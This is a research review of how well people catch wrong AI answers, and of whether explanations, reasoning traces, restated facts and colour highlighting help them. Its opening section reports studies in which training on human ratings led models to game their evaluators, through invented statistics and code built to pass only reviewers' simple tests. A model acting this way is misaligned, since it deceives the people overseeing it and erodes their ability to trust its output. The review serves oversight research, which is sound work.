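Reviewers may accept wrong answers partly because they lack time. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, but the evaluators had about three. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. This is consistent with the idea that catching errors takes effort, but neither study varied the time allowed, so it isn't clear how much more time would help. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes.

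Wen and colleagues provide better evidence that persuasive answers cause reviewers to miss errors, because they compared models before and after training on the same task. Training barely improved the models' correctness but made their wrong answers more convincing. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

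The programs became harder to check in a different way. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. Its code was also less readable, so evaluators depended more on those tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The models were small and from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the same incentive exists wherever developers train models on ratings from people who can't check everything.

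Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right from wrong. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the researchers selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers to the questions became no more accurate, though, since they could doubt an answer without knowing which one to choose instead.

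Reviewers probably accept wrong answers partly because errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and the students who sorted cell images for Epping and colleagues missed more cancerous cells when these were rare. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study were wrong and programmers still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

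Reviewers may not notice that an assistant is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult reasoning questions with a model. When nobody told participants the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong model persuaded them in 21% of cases and the right one in 67%. The models had instructions to argue for a particular answer, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary review. Still, the results suggest that people learn little from experience with an AI unless they find out when it was wrong, and they often don't find out in everyday work.

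Lack of knowledge seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly couldn't answer the exam questions themselves. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, less often than the model was. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly reports that the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Yet Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience improved accuracy, and practising physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed a typo in a drug's name.

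### Are off-premise errors easier to catch?

Off-premise errors should in principle be easier to catch than other errors, because reviewers may not need to know the subject to compare an answer with the request. None of these studies tested this idea, since none reported off-premise errors separately. A few of their results are relevant, but some support the idea and others count against it.

The most encouraging result comes from a study by Kaufman and Murali, in which programmers could compare each assertion with a written description, much as a user can compare an answer with a request. One wrong assertion left out a requirement that the inputs be integers, and 75% of programmers rejected it. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging a handful of assertions. They often compared the conditions in the assertion with those in the description one by one, and people tended to judge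 assertions correctly when they could be checked this way.

But the assertion that kept duplicates also broke a stated condition, that the elements be unique, and nearly everyone accepted it, probably because its error was harder to see. Reviewers can spot a missing integer check by comparing the two texts, but they have to work through an example to find the duplicates. Two assertions are too few to establish a pattern, but the visibility of an error could also matter for off-premise answers, such as a loan total given with or without the words "compound interest".

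A long request can also cancel the advantage. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had every fact they needed in the passage but no time to read it all. Some mismatches also take expertise to recognize. The physicians could see the child's symptoms, but only someone who knows what ketoacidosis looks like would realize that the draft had ignored something important. A reviewer who didn't write the request may not know which unstated assumptions its author would reject.

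Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle study followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though they could have checked them from the question alone. This is another reason for caution, but the participants were trying to solve puzzles rather than review answers, and the chatbot's mistakes weren't necessarily about the premises.

A direct test would show reviewers the same request with different errors in the answer. In the loan example, one group would see the compounded total, another would see the total with the multiplication slip, and a third would see the correct total, to measure false alarms. The actual test would need a longer task than the loan, because anyone who recalculates the loan from the beginning will find both errors without comparing any premises.

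## Do explanations and visible reasoning help reviewers?

Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. They help people catch wrong answers mainly when they include evidence against the answer, such as a contradiction or a conflicting source. Four studies suggest this, but two are too small to show reliably which kind of explanation works best. The studies cover the later steps, from reading a disclosure to rejecting an answer, but none tested premise disclosure itself. Their explanations defended an answer or showed the working, and weren't designed to compare the answer with the request.

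### Explanations, contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 US adults to answer eight factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of a pilot group had answered it correctly. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

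With only two possible answers, agreeing with Theta when it was wrong counts as a miss, and disagreeing when it was right counts as a false alarm:

| Theta's response | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

The explanation reduced false alarms by 11 points but increased misses by 4.6, roughly as if people had become more willing to accept answers without getting much better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Sources reduced both kinds of error, as a useful disclosure should. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the reduction in misses.

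The absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers picked questions on which the wrong answer looks plausible. As a result, participants who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants wrote one after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation. This could matter for off-premise answers, since users can discover what the model assumed by asking a follow-up question.

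Other research supports the main finding. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when given a neutral explanation than when given the predictions alone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges and found that a plausible explanation lowered their rejection of wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given one. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer in 36–39% of cases. Adding text that offered no support did so in only 10%, so the judges were responding to the apparent support, not just the extra words.

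Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of South Americans in Brazil. Participants agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, though, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

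Participants still accepted more than two thirds of the answers whose explanations refuted them. The contradictions were short and needed no specialist knowledge, so including the decisive fact is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch an error. In the loan example, rising yearly charges would similarly contradict the words "simple interest", and many readers might miss this.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source accepted its answer in 63.0% of cases, compared with 75.8% when participants had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people opened them. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on. People may use evidence more when checking is the whole task. In a fact-checking experiment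 reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim.

A smaller study by Kim and colleagues contains a rare example of someone catching a false premise. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and one asked it about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources, noticed the error and submitted the correct number.

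That worked because the size of a Go board is a public fact. A source would be much less useful for the loan, since a web page on compound interest would confirm the formula the model used. The evidence that the answer is wrong is in the user's request, which asked for simple interest.

### Arguments for and against an answer

If an explanation that defends an answer makes people too accepting, asking the model to argue against the answer as well might correct for this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared this approach with four others in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were correct. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but easy enough that they could follow an explanation.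 Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

Each group of 25 saw one kind of material:

| Material shown | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 54.0% | 25.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 51.0% | 34.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 58.0% | 26.0% | 58.3% |
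| Answer and arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 32.3% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that arguments on both sides were the only material that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't establish this. The percentages correspond to 52 misses among 96 wrong answers in the answer-only group and 45 among 96 in the group that saw both sides, a difference of seven answers. The uncertainty in that 7.3-point gap is:

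standard error = √(0.542 × 0.458/96 + 0.469 × 0.531/96) ≈ 0.072

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to 21 points better, so the results are compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. A correct interval would probably be wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and the calculation treats those verdicts as independent. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take roughly 730 wrong answers per group. Even the largest difference in misses, between showing the argument for the answer and showing arguments on both sides, could easily be due to chance.

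The smaller differences between the groups are fragile, and a second set of figures in the paper reverses one of them. When half the answers are right, the share of wrong answers caught is twice the accuracy minus the *recall*, which is the share of right answers accepted. This gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% for the answer-only group, 44.8% for the chain-of-thought group, and 53.1% for the group that saw both sides. The chain-of-thought group therefore missed slightly more wrong answers than the answer-only group, whereas in the table it missed slightly fewer. The two sets of figures apparently count slightly different numbers of responses.

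The case against showing the chain of thought is also weaker than Palod and colleagues suggest. They write that it increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but by their own figures this share was lower with the chain of thought (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). The chain of thought left misses unchanged, lowered false alarms by 14.6 points, and tied for the highest accuracy. The drop in false alarms is the largest difference from the answer-only group, though it too is doubtful after allowing for the number of comparisons.

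A chain of thought may help reviewers because confusing reasoning warns them that an answer could be wrong. When people said the chain of thought had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers in this second group were wrong. If confusing reasoning did serve as a warning, showing users a polished summary instead could remove that warning.

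Some arguments against an answer are also more informative than others. In the paper's worked example, the model had solved an integral correctly. Most of the reasons for doubting its answer describe mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or computing one term as −1 instead of 1, rather than a mistake the model made. For the loan, the equivalent would be "the interest may have been calculated incorrectly", which applies to any loan. "The request specifies simple interest, but the total is compounded" is more useful because it is specific to this answer and the reviewer can see what to check.

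Reviewers may also side with the more persuasive argument instead of the better one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side used a biased argument. They favoured that side in 62% of responses (121 of 196).

### Finding the faulty step

Showing the reasoning might also help reviewers find where an answer went wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of presenting reasoning on 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in all six formats. The researchers kept the problems it got right every time, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. The error was either an incorrect calculation or an *incorrect premise*, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicted the problem or an earlier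 step. This is the only one of the four studies that planted off-premise errors.

Participants had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. The first results column counts any response other than "no error", and the second covers only cases where the participant picked a step.

| Format | Planted errors flagged | Correct step picked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
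| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan first, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

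People noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, and they missed only 10 of 173 planted errors. That is far below the miss rates in ordinary review, and the study's design probably explains much of the difference. The solutions averaged about four steps, and participants were told to look for a faulty step. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare wrong solutions with correct ones, which few reviewers can do.

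The formats differed more in whether people could locate the error. People picked the correct step in 21 of 22 cases with plain reasoning and in 12 of 21 with the plan-first format. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few responses. This may be because a plan can introduce a wrong premise that the solution then repeats, and readers flag the repetition instead of the original. The difference in false alarms is much less certain because it is only two responses against five.

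The results don't fully fit Lim and colleagues' conclusion that simpler reasoning is easier to check. The series of smaller questions revealed the faulty step nearly as well as plain reasoning did, and the direct answer, which is simpler than plain reasoning, did poorly. The evidence that people preferred a format that served them badly is also weak, since 13 participants chose the plan-first format as the most helpful overall and 11 chose plain reasoning.

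When people in the paper's study correctly picked the step containing the error, they named the type of error in only 43 of 109 cases across all formats, and never with the plan-first format. A reviewer can reject an answer without knowing what kind of error it contains, but one who mistakes a wrong premise for an arithmetic error may ask the model to recalculate and get the same wrong answer. The paper doesn't report whether people found incorrect premises more or less often than incorrect calculations.

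### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

A reviewer's accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helped, because the reviewer might have reached the same verdict without it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this, called balanced verifiability, or *v_bal*. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly from the answer alone. For each group, it calculates the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the explanation, then averages the four shares.

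Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong (the numbers are invented):

| Group of answers | Answers | Correct verdicts with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted from the answer alone | 70 | 63 | 0.9 |
| Right, but rejected from the answer alone | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, and rejected from the answer alone | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, but accepted from the answer alone | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

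v_bal = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.6

The rater is right about 78 of the 100 answers, but the score is low because the explanations have raised the miss rate from 50% to 65%. A rater who accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but score only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues calculated their scores with three small AI models as raters, so most of their evidence is about AI judges. To check whether these raters could stand in for people, they had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the students and the AI raters was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. That difference is too small to show that the reasoning hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. The students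 had passed a screening test and could apparently check many of the answers themselves.

The study's main conclusion is that better models don't give explanations that are easier to check. The detailed results are more favourable for the additional training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The researchers followed two open models through this training on four sets of questions. Between the raw model and the released version, v_bal rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. However, most of the gain came from raters becoming better at accepting right answers. In all eight comparisons, raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer from the answer alone changed their minds more often after reading the released model's explanation than after reading the raw model's.

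One stage of this training, called direct preference optimization, looks particularly unhelpful. It trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. Of the 16 scores for wrong answers, 14 fell during this stage. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing. But they compared only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and this study did not. As a model improves, it stops making its easier mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot however it explains them.

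The same problem affects the comparison between models. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, three small models scored between 0.76 and 0.80, while four more accurate ones scored between 0.57 and 0.65. But the more accurate models made few mistakes to judge. DeepSeek-V3 got about three of 200 MATH500 problems wrong, and half of its score on that set depends on those three answers. Llama 4 Maverick made more mistakes on MATH500 and had the highest score of the seven models, even though it was 90% accurate.

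### Rewriting the explanation

If fluent explanations hide errors, a clearer layout might reveal them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations in numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language, without changing the answer. All three styles lowered v_bal by up to 0.08 on GSM8K for all three models tested. On the other question sets, the effects were small and inconsistent.

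Rewriting uncertain answers in more tentative language didn't help much either. The gains were typically below 0.02, and adding doubt to every answer usually worked about as well as adding it only where the model was least confident. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. The two results are compatible because such wording can help only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts its errors.

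Comparing several attempts worked better for mathematics. In the *reflect-and-rephrase* method, a model compares an answer with other answers to the same question and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the original explanation to point out the doubtful steps, without changing the final answer. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems.

Most of the improvement came from raters rejecting more wrong answers. Raters who saw only the answer accepted some of the mistakes that one model, Tulu 3.1, made on GSM8K. They then rejected 42% of these when shown the original explanation and 61% when shown the rewritten one. They also became slightly better at accepting Tulu 3.1's right answers, so the rewriting did more than make them suspicious. For another model, Llama 3.1, however, they rejected somewhat more right answers on the harder problems.

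The method did not consistently help on factual questions. The researchers got better results by having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the false ones in the text. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both sets of factual questions. Some gain is unsurprising when a more capable model points out the errors, but adding evidence from outside the original explanation helped more than changing its wording, which did little.

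Either method could miss an off-premise answer. Comparing five attempts will expose the mistake if the model compounds the interest in only one of them, but if it compounds in all five, the attempts will agree and the wrong answer may look more reliable. Models do repeat the same mistake when a problem resembles a familiar one, as in the environmental science test. A fact-checker that examines each claim separately could also pass the compounded loan, because every line of the calculation is true of a compound loan.

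## Does restating the user's facts help reviewers?

Restating the user's facts can help a model avoid errors, but it doesn't reliably help people catch the errors that remain. Two experiments with reviewers had opposite results. In one, people accepted more wrong answers when colours marked the user's facts. In the other, they found more errors when a colour-coded summary of the problem appeared beside the reasoning. Both experiments cover the steps from reading the displayed information to rejecting an answer. The tests on models alone cover an earlier step, whether restating the facts prevents the model from making errors.

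### Linking the answer to the question

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, developed a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. It has three steps:

1. The model rewrites the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
2. It writes a step-by-step answer and puts the matching tag around each use of a fact.
3. Software turns the tags into colours, so a fact has the same colour in the question and in the answer.

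In the loan example, "10,000 euros", "three years", "6%" and "simple interest" would each get its own colour. A reader could then look for the colour of "simple interest" in the calculation. If the model had compounded the interest, that colour would be missing or would mark a step that didn't match the phrase.

The model learns the format from eight worked examples in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues prepared separate examples for each set of questions, starting from 15 they had tagged by hand. They counted a phrase as a key fact if removing it would make the question unanswerable. By that rule, the word "simple" might go unmarked, because the loan question still looks answerable without it. Their prompt for producing further examples had a better rule for this purpose, which was to tag a phrase if replacing it with a close alternative would change the answer.

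### What restating does for the model

The researchers tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 22 sets of questions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, highlighting raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic, logic, reading and long-context questions. The gains were larger on ReasoningTrap, which consists of familiar problems with one condition changed. The paper reports an average gain of 11.4 points there, but that figure relies on an incorrect average for one model, and the individual results average 9.0.

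Those sets are small. The altered AIME set seems to have 34 problems, judging by the percentages, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's gain of 8.8 points there is three more problems solved. But accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and problem set, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

One of the paper's examples is less of a success than it looks, because Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't point out that the problem contradicts itself, with or without highlighting. The problem asks for the maximum of *ab*²*c*³*d*⁴, where the four numbers are positive and add up to 10, then adds the condition that *a* = 10 and the others are 0, which isn't positive. With ordinary prompting, the model ignored the added condition and gave the answer without it, 27,648. With highlighting, it gave 0, which matches the answer key.

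Accuracy is also an indirect measure of premise fidelity. The researchers measured fidelity more directly by having another model look for answers that contradicted or ignored something in the question. Highlighting lowered the share of such answers from 80.0% to 74.0% on one set of reading questions and from 14.5% to 14.0% on another. The paper also mentions a 26.7-point drop in contradictions on the first set, but the table it cites contains only a single worked example from a different set. The improvement in fidelity may therefore be modest.

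To separate repeating from tagging, Nguyen and colleagues ran four of the models on six sets of questions with parts of the method removed. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| Prompt | Mean accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step answer | 81.5% | – |
| Repeat the question, no tags | 83.2% | +1.7 |
| Repeat the question, tag only the question | 83.2% | +1.7 |
| Repeat the question, tag only the answer | 83.3% | +1.8 |
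| Repeat the question, tag both | 85.6% | +4.1 |

Repeating the question produced less than half of the gain. Tagging only one side added almost nothing, so the benefit seems to come from linking each step to a fact. In another test, moving the tags in the worked answers to arbitrary phrases removed 2.1 points of the method's 3.3-point advantage.

It is less certain that repeating the question helps than the table suggests. On one set of algebra questions, repeating the question lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.0% to 70.0%. In a larger comparison covering 17 sets, two models and five runs, repeating the question added only 0.5 points and the full method added 1.8, while results varied by one or two points between runs.

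#### Training a model to highlight

Very small models couldn't learn the format from examples, so the researchers trained two of them on 3,187 highlighted answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, they trained copies on the same number of ordinary step-by-step answers. They tested all versions on five sets of questions that were not in the training data, three of them from ReasoningTrap.

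| Model | Before training | After ordinary answers | After highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.3% | 16.7% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.1% | 19.2% | 25.0% |

(The paper gives 27.0% for the last figure, but the five scores behind it average 25.0%.)

One test question was a version of the infertile-rabbit puzzle with lions. The Qwen model trained on ordinary answers calculated 8,192 pairs after 13 months. The one trained on highlighted answers noted that the lions would never reproduce and answered that there would be one pair. Training on highlighted answers also lowered both models' *attention entropy*:

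*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the model's attention that goes to the *i*th token, and a lower value of the measure means more concentrated attention. The measure fell from 2.15 to 1.77 in Qwen and from 1.67 to 1.52 in Llama. This is consistent with the models focusing on fewer facts, though it doesn't show whether those were the right facts.

These models have about one billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people use. Highlighting made no average difference for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which often copied the worked examples into its answers. Models that reason at length may not benefit either. According to The Decoder's *"Highlighted Chain of Thought" prompting boosts LLM accuracy and verifiability*, which covered an earlier version of the research, reasoning models gained little or nothing and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse.

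#### Simply repeating the request

Research on plain repetition suggests why reasoning models gain less. A language model processes text in order, so it can't use later words when processing earlier ones. If the user gives the loan's figures first and mentions simple interest last, the model processes the figures before it reaches that condition. When the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole request when processing the second copy of each figure.

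In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven models from early 2025 or before. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Their significance threshold was lenient enough that chance alone would produce about seven significant results, including both gains and losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The gain was largest when models had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

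When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in five of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that such reasoning often begins by repeating the request anyway. An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found no effect from repetition, but it repeated only the question and not the accompanying text, which contains the facts that matter for premise fidelity.

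Reasoning models often restate the request without being told to. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found restatements at the start of 71–86% of the chains of thought that three open models wrote for school mathematics problems. When they inserted a restatement into failed attempts, accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models but did not improve for a model without reasoning training.

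Restating may also make a model more committed to a mistake. For one model, Hao and colleagues measured how much more probable its later reasoning became when the restatement came first:

gain = *L*(*s* | *x*, *e*) − *L*(*s* | *x*)

*L* is the average log-probability per token, *x* is the request, *e* is the restatement and *s* is the reasoning that follows. The gain was 1.14 for correct answers and 1.29 for wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the restatement can act like confirmation bias, making the model assign a higher probability to flawed but coherent reasoning. Reviewers who can't see the chain of thought won't see the restatement either.

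### What highlighting does to reviewers

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether answers to school mathematics problems and questions about short passages were correct. Each student judged ten answers from a pool of 120, half of them wrong, and had two minutes for each. One group saw the coloured highlights and the other saw the same answers with the tags removed, so the experiment tested the effect of marking facts rather than repeating them.

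Students with highlights accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% for students without them. But they rejected only 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2%. Highlighting also cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds.

Most of this looks like a greater readiness to accept answers. Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether the students also became worse at telling right from wrong:

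*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a higher *d*′ means better discrimination. The group averages give a *d*′ of about 1.39 without highlights and 1.14 with them. So highlighting apparently made the students more trusting and slightly worse at spotting errors, although a calculation from averages is only approximate.

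The evidence for the harm (more misses) is stronger than the evidence for the benefit (fewer false alarms). Students varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, and each group had only about 31 people. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in misses is roughly 4 to 30 points. The interval for the change in false alarms runs from a 7-point increase to an 18-point reduction, so the true benefit could be zero.

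The scoring may have exaggerated both differences, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. The group without highlights was slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have increased both its correct rejections and its false alarms. If timeouts explained the whole difference in false alarms and were equally common for right and wrong answers, about 6.7% of the plain answers would be extra timeouts. Those would account for only about 3 points of the 17-point difference in misses. Timeouts could explain more if students spent longer on wrong answers.

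#### The break-even point

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and on that mix highlighting lowered the share of correct verdicts from 75.5% to 69.7%. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it would help in practice, because models are usually right. If *M* is the model's accuracy, the share of correct verdicts is:

*M* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *M*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

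Highlighting adds 5.66 points to the first share and takes 17.38 from the second. It therefore raises the total only when:

*M* × 5.66 > (1 − *M*) × 17.38, so *M* > 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66) ≈ 75.4%

The table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers from models of different accuracy. Each cell gives the result with highlights, then the result without them.

| Model accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
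|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 226 / 139 | 78 / 106 | 69.7% / 75.5% |
| 75% | 113 / 69 | 116 / 159 | 77.1% / 77.2% |
| 90% | 45 / 28 | 140 / 191 | 81.5% / 78.2% |
| 99% | 5 / 3 | 154 / 210 | 84.2% / 78.8% |

With highlighting, reviewers accept more wrong answers at every level of model accuracy. Above the break-even point, highlighting looks better only because it prevents a larger number of needless rejections. When the model is right 90% of the time, reviewers accept 17 more wrong answers per 1,000 but make 51 fewer needless rejections. At that accuracy, highlighting does more harm than good if a missed error is more than three times as harmful as a needless rejection, which is probably the case for a medical dose or a contract.

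Overall accuracy is a poor standard, since a reviewer who accepted every answer from the same 90%-accurate model without reading it would score higher than both groups. The break-even point is also uncertain. If the true reduction in false alarms is zero, highlighting would not be worthwhile for catching errors at any level of model accuracy, though it might still save time.

### Why highlights can mislead

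The examples that fooled students suggest several ways this can happen. One question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned kicks of 46 and 19 yards, then a final one of 37 yards. The model didn't highlight the last kick and answered two instead of three. Anyone who looked only at the coloured phrases would see support for the answer.

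Correct highlights can hide a mistake too. In another problem, a youth club covers a fifth of the cost of a 420-yen festival, and the organizer already has 90 yen. The model marked the right facts and worked out the club's share as 84 yen but didn't subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246. The colours showed that the model had used the club's contribution somewhere, but not whether it had used it correctly.

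Llama-3.1-70B changed a fact when it restated a passage about 1,003 Korean immigrants, including 802 men and 231 women and children. It gave the number of women and children as 201, subtracted that from 802 and answered 601 instead of 571. The paper treats this as a copying error. But 802 and 231 add up to 1,033, while 802 and 201 add up to 1,003, so the model may have corrected an inconsistency in the request without saying so. Either way, a reviewer who compared the answer only with the restatement would find that they matched.

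Models don't always restate long requests in full. In one set of puzzles, the questions averaged 3,244 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro's restatements averaged only 608. The model chooses which facts to include in a restatement that short, so it is more likely to leave out a fact it may have overlooked. Copying the whole request makes the output much longer. For two sets of questions about passages, the restated question made up 77% of the model's output.

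### A summary beside the reasoning

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, borrowed the coloured highlights but built more around them. They compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. All three kept the problem on the left, with a short summary of its key values underneath, and showed the reasoning on the right. Each value had the same colour everywhere. The displays differed in how they presented the reasoning:

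- Interactive text showed one written step at a time.
- Interactive code showed each step as a line of simplified program code, with a panel tracking the values.
- The interactive graph showed values as boxes, with connecting lines for the operations.

The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format. The students judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and had to name the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. They had no time limit.

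| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People gave significantly more accurate verdicts, and were significantly better at finding the faulty step, with each interactive format than with ordinary text. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly in accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that the graph is best. No pair of formats differed significantly in time either. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of those results are probably misprints.

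A more serious weakness of the percentage of correct verdicts is that a display could raise it simply by making students more suspicious. Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, the same proportion as in the full pool of 450 wrong solutions and 50 right ones. Someone who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. With only one right solution per student, or about 31 per format, the experiment could not measure false alarms with any precision.

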